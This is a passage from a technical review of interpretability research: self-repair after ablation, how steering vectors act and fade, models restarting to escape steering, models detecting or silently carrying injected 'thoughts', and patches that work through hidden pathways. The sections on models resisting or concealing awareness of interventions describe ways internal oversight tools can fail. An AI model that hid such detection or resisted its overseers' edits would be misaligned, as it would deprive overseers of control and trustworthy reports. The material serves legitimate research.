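Nobody ablates a model's components while people use it, so the ability to survive ablation seems wasteful. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But McGrath's team found the Hydra effect in a model trained without dropout. They conjecture that training updates might occasionally break a component by accident, which would favour networks that can compensate.

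Self-repair could also be a side effect of how models build up a prediction. Under the iterative-inference hypothesis, each layer refines the prediction, and later layers correct the remaining errors. Several heads can do the same job, and the earliest one normally does it. If a researcher ablates that head, a later head does the job because it is still undone.

Rushing and Nanda offer some evidence for this. When they tripled the output of a head in GPT-2 Medium and added it to the head's own input, the head's direct effect fell, as if its job were already done. But some heads responded to their own output by contributing more. Backup heads also copy names in ordinary text, and they begin to do so on the name task if they receive the input that the main name movers normally get. Other tasks need several steps in a fixed order, which makes it harder for a later head to compensate. The researchers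 had also noticed that induction heads didn't seem to be repaired, although the small losses in larger GPT-2 models may count against that observation.

In the four smaller Pythia models, the correct name's lead rose above its final value in the middle layers and then fell. Gupta and colleagues propose a related explanation for suppression, that it corrects this overshoot. If so, removing some of the heads that cause the overshoot leaves less to correct. The overshoot and the suppression broadly rose and fell together across training, which fits the explanation, but something else could have caused both.

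Some suppression may just reflect heads that serve several tasks. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) finds that some heads associated with function vectors support the correct answer while others oppose it. A head that helps on one task can oppose the correct answer on another.

### Freezing later components

A freezing test shows whether a later component's response makes up for a loss. It takes three runs on the same prompt:

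1. Run the unedited model and save the later component's output.
2. Ablate the earlier component and let everything after it respond.
3. Repeat the ablation, but force the later component to keep its saved output.

If the score is lower in the third run than in the second, the later component's response was raising the score. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and found that also freezing the eight backup heads lowered the score by another 0.57 logits. The backups' direct effect had risen by about 1.1, roughly twice that drop. The drop may have been smaller because other components adjusted when the backups could not.

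Gupta and colleagues froze two groups of heads, first the backups alone and then the backups and suppressing heads together. They chose ablations that removed similar amounts of direct effect from each model. All figures are in logits, and a negative loss means that the score improved:

| Pythia model | Direct effect removed | Loss with nothing frozen | Loss with backups frozen | Loss with both groups frozen |
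|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, the suppressing heads did most of the repair. In the 12-billion-parameter model, freezing the backups increased the loss by 0.30, even though the net change in direct effect across the other attention heads was only 0.07. This model therefore still had useful backups, but something else may have cancelled much of their help. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the loss with both groups frozen was twice the direct effect removed. This suggests that the ablation also disrupted other components, and that repair had been hiding some of the disruption.

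Freezing is itself an edit, so it needs controls. Gupta's team also froze heads that had barely responded, which shows how much damage freezing does in general. Gong and colleagues froze the normalisation factor too and found that the backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance, so rescaling could explain only a small part of it.

Together, direct effects and ablations suggest which test to run next:

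| Direct effect | Loss after ablation | Likely explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | The rest of the network makes up for the loss | Freeze later components and the normalisation factor |
| Large | About as large | The component matters and little replaces it | Try other prompts |
| Near zero | Large | The component works through later ones | Freeze later components one group at a time |
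| Near zero | Near zero | The component is unimportant here, or it is an idle backup | Ablate it again with the suspected main components removed |

The last row could also include a component that matters through its influence on later layers, but whose loss those layers repair. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that their formula covers only the repair of direct effects.

### How attention reads a steering vector

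Freezing can also show how a successful edit reaches the output. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) studied vectors that change how often a model refuses requests, using one model each from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

An attention head computes scores, which determine how much it takes from each earlier token, and values, which determine what it takes. For every new token, the researchers ran the model without the vector and saved all the attention scores. They then ran it with the vector, but replaced the new scores with the saved ones. Steering lost only 8.83% of its effect on average. When they replaced the values instead, it lost 64%. The vector therefore worked mainly by changing the values rather than the scores.

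This is less surprising given that the team added the same vector at every token position. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so, apart from differences in normalisation, it receives one full copy of the vector however those weights are split among tokens. The effect of a vector added at only one position might depend much more on the scores, because a head that puts no weight on that position would not receive it.

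The vector also acted through the MLPs. Removing it from their inputs reduced the effect by 45%, and removing it from the inputs to the attention values reduced it by 47%. About a tenth of the connections between components recovered 85% of the effect, and vectors built in three different ways acted through largely the same connections. Cheng and colleagues tested only one kind of behaviour and one layer in each model, so other vectors may act through different connections.

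They also found one later head in the Gemma model that counteracted the edit by writing the opposite of the intended concept, although the vector succeeded overall.

### What this means for added vectors

Most evidence on self-repair comes from ablation, which removes something the model normally computes. Adding a vector can instead introduce activity that later layers rarely or never receive. The ablation results make it plausible that later layers also compensate for added vectors, but they don't show how often or how strongly.

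Ahmad's graded edits link removing a signal to steering. Setting a neuron halfway between its values for two statements removes a signal, and pushing it further adds the opposite signal, much as steering does. The same later units counteracted both changes. Their response grew linearly with the size of the edit up to full reversal, then levelled off, so a very strong edit may overcome it. However, these edits changed one or two neurons, while a typical steering vector changes a whole layer's activity.

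*Subliminal Clocks* (2026) describes a more direct case in language models that generate text by diffusion. The experiment shifted the models' internal representation of how far generation had progressed, starting at layer 6. Probes, small programs trained to read that quantity from the models' activity, showed it drifting back in later layers. By the final layers it nearly matched its unedited value, although extreme shifts left a lasting difference.

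A change can fade without later layers opposing it. Shih and colleagues tested function vectors on one task each in Qwen and Llama, starting from prompts whose worked examples had wrong answers. They replaced the activity at the last token of one layer with the activity from a prompt with correct examples. This had less than 2% of the effect of making the same replacement at that layer and every later one. Function vectors produced 54% of the reference effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but they were 77 and 26 times as long as the natural difference between the two prompts. At natural length, they had almost no effect.

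The smaller edits might have had a weak effect because later layers cancelled them. But the effect would also be weak if later layers kept using the misleading examples, which were still in the prompt, or if the edits were too small to leave an activation plateau.

Shih's team also added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. Subtracting it soon afterwards removed the effect on the task, while subtracting it near the end of the network left much of the effect. The early layers had therefore not turned the vector into a change that could last without it. Anything that weakens the vector as it passes through the network can also weaken this kind of edit, whether or not that response counts as self-repair.

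The self-repair formula is a poor guide here because a vector added in the middle of a network is often meant to work through later components, so a difference between its direct effect and the change in the logit could be intended. Freezing every later component would block the vector's intended effects through them as well as any compensation. A better test is to freeze one group of later components at a time at its unedited output while keeping the vector in place. If steering gets stronger, that group was counteracting the edit, and if it gets weaker, the group was contributing to the edit's effect.

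## Following a steered model through a long answer

An edit that changes the first token can still lose its effect later in the answer, because each new token also depends on the text the model has already generated. The first token depends only on the prompt and the steering vector, but the two-hundredth also depends on the 199 steered tokens before it.

The text a steered model has already written can strengthen the edit, much as examples in a prompt make a behaviour more likely. It can also undo the edit, because an answer that has gone off topic gives the model something to correct. Even if a correction is rare at any one token, it becomes more likely over a long answer. If a steered model had a 1 in 8,000 chance of starting to correct itself at each token, a test of the first token would almost never catch it. But 1 − (1 − 1/8,000)³⁰⁰ is about 0.037, so nearly 4% of 300-token answers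 would contain a correction.

Steering changes the model's cache as well as its words. The cache stores the numbers that attention heads use from earlier tokens, so the model doesn't have to recompute them. If the researcher later removes the steering vector, its effects remain in the cache for the tokens processed while it was active.

The effect of steering doesn't always fade over a long answer. *VERS* (2026) steered a reasoning model at about 36 paragraph breaks per answer to reduce its doubts, and the effect was as strong at the end as at the start. To separate the effect of the edit from that of the words, the study ran the same 789 finished answers through the model with and without the edit. On the 1% of tokens that came right after an edited break, the edit typically changed the token's probability by a factor of 793. It could affect the other tokens only through the cache. However,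 reducing doubt doesn't obviously conflict with the user's question, so the question may have done little to make the model correct itself.

### Steering models off topic

McKenzie and colleagues asked five models 38 practical questions, such as how to add fractions or fold a fitted sheet. They added the direction of an unrelated SAE latent at every token of the answer, so that the edit clearly clashed with the question. The models were Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B and the Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. For each question, the researchers excluded the 100 latents most active in the model's normal answer. Where latents had labels, they also excluded the more abstract ones, because a sudden turn to Hawaiian tourism is easier to recognise as a mistake than a change in tone.

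The team set each latent's strength so that first attempts would score about 30 out of 100 on average. Claude 4.5 Haiku rated how well each attempt answered the question, and counted a new attempt only where the text openly started again. Without steering, the models averaged 88 to 92, and none of 7,892 answers contained a restart.

The researchers use the term "endogenous steering resistance" for a model's recovery while it is being steered. They measure it as the share of answers in which the model restarts and improves on its first attempt. Llama-3.3-70B did this in 3.8% of 4,877 answers. It restarted in 7.4%, so about half of its restarts helped. The other four models each recovered in under 1% of answers.

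In one case, the team asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while boosting a latent for human body positions. Hodgeson (2026) describes the result in *Endogenous Steering Resistance*, an article from AE Studio, the company behind much of the research. The model began by saying that the method depends "on the position of the bodies" and discussed standing, sitting and lying. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sound explanation of probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. Hodgeson writes that the model completely ignored the distraction after restarting, but the second attempt included a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends. The edit would have looked far more successful to someone who read only the opening than to someone who read only the ending.

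Recovery was most common when the edit was slightly weaker than the calibrated level, so that the answer went visibly off topic but the model could still write coherently. Stronger edits produced repetition. The source of the vector mattered less than the strength of the edit. With vectors made from random Wikipedia articles instead of SAE latents, Llama-3.3-70B recovered in 3.6% of 278 answers.

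### What triggers a restart

The model might restart because later layers respond to the disturbance in its activity, or because the words it has already written don't answer the question. To test the second explanation, McKenzie and colleagues took the openings of steered, off-topic answers and gave them to Llama-3.3-70B as the start of its own answer. They let it continue without steering, which removed both the vector and its traces in the cache.

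| Condition | Answers with a restart | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, after 500 characters of off-topic text | 7.0% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, after 1,100 characters | 13.5% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, after 1,500 characters | 11.3% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, after 2,000 characters | 11.9% | about 95% |
| Steered throughout, same questions | 2–3% | about 50% |

Off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart. It's less certain that steering makes restarts rarer, because the steered comparison left out cases where the model had corrected itself too early to produce enough off-topic text for the experiment. The restart rate in the main experiment was 7.4%, about the same as the unsteered rate after 500 characters. The difference in success is easier to interpret, because a steered model that restarts has to answer the question with the vector still pushing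 it towards the wrong subject, unlike an unsteered one.

The experiment doesn't prove that the steered model restarted for the same reason. It could also have restarted partly in response to the disturbance, but the restarts alone aren't evidence that it did.

### Staying on topic after the restart

Once the model has written a few sensible sentences about probability, those sentences might be enough to keep it on the subject. McKenzie and colleagues tested this with 447 answers in which Llama-3.3-70B had recovered. They compared the text after the restart with two other passages, all written with steering active, and scored each for relevance:

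| Steered text | Average score |
|---|---|
| An answer with no on-topic text before it | 8.7 |
| A continuation of an on-topic passage written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its restart | 54.5 |

The on-topic passage, which was as long as the model's recovered text, raised the score by about 22 points. The real recoveries scored about 46 points above the baseline, so recent on-topic text can account for roughly half the improvement.

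The researchers suggest that the other half could come from internal mechanisms that the restart triggers, or from the restart's wording. A sentence that admits a mistake may be a stronger cue than an ordinary paragraph on the right subject. The comparison may also favour the real recoveries, since the team chose those answers because they recovered, while the other continuations also included failures. A fairer test would cut the recovered answers off just after the restart and generate several new steered continuations from each.

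### Removing the latents linked to recovery

To look for internal mechanisms, the team compared answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one, and found 26 latents whose activity differed. Setting them to zero during steering lowered Llama-3.3-70B's recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8% and hardly changed the quality of first attempts. When the team instead zeroed random latents with similar activity, the rate was 4.2%, so the drop wasn't a general effect of zeroing latents.

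About half of the 26 latents were at least as active when the answer was on topic as when it was off topic, so they don't seem to be simple detectors of off-topic text. On 20 new questions, the recovery rate fell from 5.0% to 3.3% when the team removed only the latents that were more active on off-topic text, and to 2.9% when they removed only the others. Each condition had about 240 answers, so these are differences of four or five recoveries.

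In 146 recovered answers, the latents were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic part as in answers that never went wrong, and their activity began to change before the restart appeared. The latents could still be responding to the off-topic words. The ablation shows that they contribute to recovery, but not that they monitor the model's internal activity.

### Prompts, training and model size

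Adding one instruction to the prompt had a much larger effect than the ablation. When told to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 31.7% of answers and recovered in 14.8%. Its first attempts were about as bad as before, and still only about half the restarts helped, so the instruction made the model restart more often without making it better at recovering. Training Llama-3.1-8B on invented examples of self-correction also led to more restarts but no higher success rate.

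This comparison doesn't establish that large models resist steering and small ones don't, although some other experiments have found larger models harder to steer. Only one model had more than 27 billion parameters, and its training also differed from the others'. The researchers steered it 41% of the way through its layers, compared with 48% to 62% in the others, which left more layers to respond to the edit. They chose that layer partly because it gave clearer recoveries.

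The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* treats recovery in Llama-3.3-70B, released in December 2024, as an early warning and calls for tests on larger models. Its author tried to make Gemma 3 models say that a caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. The larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The author suspects this is mostly because larger models store facts more redundantly, which would make them hard to steer on such questions even if they never detected a problem.

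The recovery rates also leave out answers that returned to the subject without an explicit correction. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second scoring method to catch these, but a person who checked 40 answers found it unreliable. Answers that the automatic judge had rated at least 8 out of 10 for recovery received an average of 3.3 from the person. Some had never gone off topic, and others stayed mildly off topic throughout. The total recovery rate is therefore unknown, and a smaller model that rarely writes "wait" might still recover without it.

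### Whether a model can report the vector itself

A model can correct off-topic text without detecting the vector that caused it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested detection on its own in several Claude models. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activity, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey added a vector for one of 50 randomly chosen words.

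An answer counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the injected word, then named the word correctly and stayed coherent. The order matters because a model that has already written an out-of-place word could infer from its own text that something is wrong. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, succeeded about 20% of the time. It reported no injections in 100 trials without one.

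In one failed trial, the model denied any injection, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, and only then said it had detected something. This is closer to Llama's restarts than to detection from internal activity alone. In another, the model denied an injection and then mentioned that the ocean was calm, while the vector for "ocean" was active. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the vector.

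A vector could also make a model more likely to say yes to anything. Lindsey found no such tendency on unrelated questions, but *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that this bias produced the apparent detection in small models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found both the bias and some detection beyond it in two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported 54% of injections and had no false alarms in 30 unsteered trials. At some layers, however, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. At one of the better layers, it also claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so the bias didn't explain all of those reports.

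Qwen was much worse at naming the injected word. Its accuracy did not exceed 14% at any layer, and 75% of its wrong answers were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect something unusual without being able to identify it.

Models may detect only that something is unusual. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a subject, but left its activity unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts. Even when given a choice between a manipulated prompt and manipulated activity, the models couldn't reliably tell the two apart. This weakens the claim that models can inspect their own activity. But a general sense that something is odd might still be enough to change a steered model's behaviour, which would be a problem for anyone who wants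 it to behave as if nothing had happened.

### Detection that a model doesn't report

A model may carry information about an injection and still deny that the injection happened. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first turn of a conversation and removed the steering vector before asking about it. They fixed the words of that turn in advance, so the model could learn of the injection only from the cache.

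With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model might access its earlier activity, the probability rose to 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without. When they applied the model's final readout to its intermediate layers, a strong "yes" appeared after layer 48 of 64 and weakened sharply in the last two or three layers. The result depended heavily on the prompt and the model. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%. Injection also shifted Qwen's answers to some confusing factual questions, though by less, so part of the effect may be general uncertainty.

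*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) suggests that models might stay silent about injections because training a chat model to refuse requests may also teach it to deny having internal states. In Gemma 3 27B, removing a direction associated with refusal raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. But the training also helps, since the base version claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one.

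Steering can change a model's behaviour without making the model more willing to report the injected state. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injected "pain" states that altered what models did and remained readable from their internal activity. Apart from one small increase of 2.2 percentage points, the models reported these states no more often than matched controls.

### Training a model to detect steering

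Detection becomes much more reliable with training. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to say whether a vector was present and which concept it stood for, using 500 concepts for training and 121 others for testing. After training, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the new vectors, up from 7.9%. It named the concept correctly 71.2% of the time and raised no false alarms on unsteered prompts.

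They explain why this should be learnable with a formula for how far a vector stands out from normal variation:

signal-to-noise ratio = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

Here α is the strength, v is the vector and Σ describes how the model's activity normally varies from prompt to prompt. In the simplest case, where v has length 1 and the activity varies along it independently of other directions, the ratio is α divided by the normal spread in that direction. A strength of 6 gives a ratio of 3 if the spread is 2, but 0.5 if the spread is 12. Detection should therefore rise steeply once the strength passes a certain level. In Gemma 2 9B, detection rose from 0% at a strength of 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2.

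The trained models didn't become general detectors of interference. Gemma detected at least 64% of vectors whose cosine similarity to the kind used in training was about 0.7 or more, but under 10% of those with a similarity below 0.3. It also didn't flag most random vectors, though Rivera and Africa had trained it not to.

They then tested whether detection helped the models resist. They took 150 factual questions and steered each model towards a particular wrong answer, at six strengths. Every trained model gave that wrong answer more often than its untrained version:

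| Model | Vectors detected, before and after training | Steered wrong answers, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% → 90.8% | 14.1% → 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% → 95.5% | 21.2% → 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0% → 50.0% | 33.0% → 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% → 43.3% | 33.0% → 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% → 85.5% | 24.2% → 28.6% |

This doesn't mean that detecting a vector makes a model easier to steer. Qwen 2.5 7B learned to detect most vectors but became only slightly more steerable, while Llama 3 8B detected half as many and its steerability increased more. Part of the increase comes from differences in coherence. At the highest steering strength, 55% of the untrained Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent and couldn't count as the chosen wrong answer, while the trained version stayed fluent and gave that answer clearly.

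The training also did general damage. Gemma's score on a set of school maths problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Without any steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1%. When steered with a compliance vector, it complied more often than the original model at every steering strength. Training the same models for as long on an unrelated task would help show how much of the lost resistance comes from learning to detect vectors.

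Rivera and Africa suggest that the trained model turns the vector into a signal it can report, but that nothing uses this signal to cancel the vector's effect on the answer. In a long answer, the report itself could help the model cancel that effect, because every token after the report can draw on it. The model card for *aware-resistant-v1*, a developer's add-on for Qwen2.5-7B, describes a model that names the injected concept and still answers the question correctly in the same output. A developer's description is weak evidence, but the idea is easy to test. One model could be steered on the same questions with and without a request to report any injection before it answers.

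## Checking that an edit worked by the intended route

An edit that has the intended effect throughout the output may still have worked through a path that the model doesn't normally use. The outputs then look right until someone uses the edit in a new context, where that path may have a different effect.

### How a patch can create a new path

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda demonstrate the problem with a tiny network that returns whatever number it receives. For an input x, its three hidden units and its output are

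h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected, because its weight is zero. The second unit could change the output but is dormant, because it stays at 0 for every input.

Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher patches in activity from a run with an input of 5:

| What the researcher patches | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
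|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The disconnected unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The dormant unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| All three units | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The sum of the disconnected and dormant directions | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching along a direction replaces only the activity along that direction. In the last row, the direction is v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The amount along v is 1/√2 in the original run and 5/√2 in the other, so the patch adds (4/√2)·v = (2, 2, 0). This difference comes entirely from the disconnected unit, but the patch splits it equally between that unit and the dormant one. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had patched the third unit.

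However, the third unit still holds 1, and the dormant unit holds 2, a value that no input produces. If another part of a larger network also read the third unit, it would still behave as if the input were 1.

Language models have many dimensions where this can happen. An MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activity have no effect on the rest of the model.

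### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small, on the name task used to study self-repair. The model relies partly on a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second, and earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to it. The researchers patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the names. They chose a direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to adjust a direction until patching along it changes the output as intended.

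| What the researchers patched | Average reduction in the right name's lead | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
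| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Reducing the right name's lead by more than 100% puts the wrong name ahead. In the MLP, the learned direction removed nearly half of that lead, but patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. Most of the direction's effect also depended on a part of it that no later layer can read. DAS can find a real signal as well as a false one. The direction it learned in the residual stream passed the same checks and had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most changes which name the name-mover heads attend to.

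The researchers found the same pattern with facts in GPT-2 XL. Editing along some directions changed the model's completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from Paris to Rome, but removing the disconnected part of those directions eliminated the effect. This may explain why other researchers could rewrite a fact by changing the weights of layers that didn't seem to store it.

### Whether to call it an illusion

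Makelov's team call these results an illusion, but Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) write in *Whose Effect Is It?* that Wu's team would read well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". Wu's team also dispute how often the problem arises in practice, according to Liu and Chen (2026) in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*.

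Checking the route is difficult partly because the same layer can be described in two ways. Either the patch combines a disconnected direction with a dormant one, or the layer contains two directions that both carry the signal and normally cancel, and the patch disturbs only one of them. In the three-unit network, both descriptions are equally valid, because a different choice of axes for the hidden units turns the "illusory" direction into the ordinary one. Makelov and colleagues think that cancellation is unlikely in real models, because almost every MLP between two communicating components would need a perfectly matched pair of directions. They also found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which is hard to explain as learned structure.

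Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a measurement that doesn't depend on settling this. They compare the effect of a learned direction with the effect of patching the whole state at the same place. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

Suppose that two runs differ by Δ = (1, 0), and that the output rises fastest in the direction w = (1, 1). Patching along a direction d of length 1 changes the output by

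effect = (d · w)(d · Δ)

Patching the whole state has an effect of w · Δ = 1. Patching only the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and patching only the direction perpendicular to that has an effect of −0.207. If w is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole state has no effect, but patching the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5, because the halfway direction combines a disconnected direction with a dormant one, as in the three-unit network.

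Training that keeps rewarding a larger effect favours these halfway directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS directions in fourteen models at the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has the same effect as replacing the whole input. With the usual training objective, the median effect of the learned directions was 1.64 to 3.00 times the whole-state effect, depending on the model. When the objective was instead to match the whole-state effect, the learned directions typically differed from it by 3%.

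They found similar excesses inside six small models, at 16,489 of the 18,221 places that a change of input could reach. In one set of film reviews, copying the whole state at the word "cherished" moved the answer by 9% of the total effect, but copying one learned direction moved it by 86%. Freezing the later attention patterns removed 89% of the direction's effect, so the direction had worked mainly by changing how much later tokens attended to that word.

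If patching a direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state, that doesn't prove the route is wrong. The residual-stream direction that Makelov's team accept as genuine had an effect of 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole state. A direction that works where the whole state does nothing is more suspicious. Tanyel and Ayvaz found 4,300 places where the learned direction had a clear positive effect but even a more generous version of whole-state patching did not, although the typical effect there was only 4% of the total. They tested patching, so their figures may not apply to added vectors.

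### Harmless and pernicious departures

Steering vectors can also work through unusual pathways. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, found that edits made with average differences, SAEs and DAS all produced activity outside the model's normal range. They call such a departure harmless if it doesn't affect the computation under study. For example, if the next layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 is harmless because W(h + v) = Wh. They call a departure pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning one that stays inactive on natural inputs, and so misleads the researcher about how the model works.

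Their worked example uses an ordinary difference of averages. A small network receives four numbers, and three units then compute

- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, b − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network assigns an input to class A if the sum of the units is above zero. The two natural inputs in class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those in class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The steering vector from B to A is the average of the class A inputs minus the average of the class B inputs, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

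| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input plus vector | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input plus vector | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The vector changes the classification of both B inputs to A. On the second input it works through unit 1, which a natural A input also activates. On the first it works through unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural inputs. One vector can therefore work through the normal route on one input and a hidden pathway on another, and the final answer doesn't show which.

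Grant and colleagues then moved the edited activity to the nearest mixture of natural A inputs. The sum fell to zero, which they take to confirm that the hidden pathway was responsible. But the same correction also made the edit fail on the second B input, where it had worked without using unit 3. Making edited activity look natural can therefore block a normal route as well as an abnormal one.

The hidden pathway can produce unintended outputs in other contexts. Grant and colleagues added a third class, C, whose score depends on both unit 3 and a number supplied by the context. When that number is 0.5, the network still classifies the edited first B input as A. At 0.9, it classifies the input as C, although without the edit it would still choose B. They call this a dormant behavioural change. Testing every possible context for such changes is impractical, so they recommend reporting how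 far an edit departs from normal activity and testing it in varied contexts.

Grant and colleagues also tested a way to reduce departures from natural activity. While training a DAS direction, they penalized edited activity for its distance from the average natural activity for the values the edit was meant to set. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the edited activity closer to normal without lowering accuracy. In an artificial task, directions trained with a version of the penalty also transferred better to new classes. But the penalty reduces every kind of departure, and they had no general method for identifying the harmful ones.

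### Planting hidden pathways to test the tests

In an ordinary model, nobody knows for certain which edits worked by the wrong route. Liu and Chen solved this by planting hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways stay inactive on every unedited prompt in the benchmark, but an edit can activate them. Switching them off shows whether a successful edit depended on them. In the main tasks, the models chose between "is" and "are", or between "he" and "she".

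Liu and Chen first tried measuring how far the edited activity lay from natural activity at the place of the edit. A useful measure should rank wrong-route successes as more unusual than right-route ones. Distance to the nearest natural example did this only 20% to 62% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. On the pronoun task it scored below 50% in every model, so the wrong-route successes were typically closer to natural activity. Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit can change the answer through a planted pathway, while the normal route often needs a larger one. An edit that stays close to natural activity may therefore still take the wrong route.

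Their alternative looks at later layers. For each later MLP neuron, they record the range of activity in natural runs that give the same answer. They then repeat the edit while keeping every neuron within its range. The hidden-pathway contribution is

HPC = (lead with the edit − lead with the edit and limits) / typical natural lead

The lead is how far ahead the chosen answer is in logits, and a negative result counts as zero. If the edit gives a lead of 3 and the limits reduce it to 0.5, the edited answer loses 2.5 logits of its lead. With a typical lead of 2, HPC = 1.25, which means the edited answer has lost more than a typical lead's worth of support.

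HPC ranked the successes correctly 82% to 100% of the time when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their natural ranges. It did much worse when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, scoring 39% to 70% in the three larger models. Moving the later activity towards similar natural examples before applying the limits raised the score to between 73% and 85% in most of those tests, but the score was still only 48% on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B.

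DAS often found the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when these pathways pushed neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes depended mostly on them. When Liu and Chen added a penalty for unusual activity in the later layers of GPT-2 Small, that share fell from nearly all successes to under 5%, while the overall success rate fell by only 6 to 11 percentage points.

In the original models, without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful edits of the standard kinds had an HPC above 1. This suggests that few of them worked by driving neurons out of range, but the same cut-off detected no more than 2.6% of the planted cases in which only the combination was unusual. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the most obvious directions in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on the verb task had an HPC above 1. These are only possible cases of a wrong route, because later layers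 can also react to the limits themselves.

### Editing a value that the next step uses

A more direct test is to change the next instruction, as in the earlier example of a running total. Shih and colleagues did this with a task that has both a hidden and a visible value.

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was fine-tuned to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. One version of the task uses the rules for multiplying quaternions, in which order matters (i × j = k, but j × i = −k). The letter depends only on which moves have occurred, while the sign, called the "hidden bit", also depends on their order. A second version uses the dihedral group, another set of eight states with different rules for the hidden bit.

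The researchers edited the activity at the token for the current hidden bit, so that internally it represented the opposite value. They left the written token unchanged. The edit was a difference of averages, restricted to 16 directions. Suppose the written state is k and the edit changes it internally to −k. The right answer then depends on the next move:

| Next move | Result from k | Result from −k |
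|---|---|---|
| Multiply by i | −j | +j |
| Multiply by j | +i | −i |

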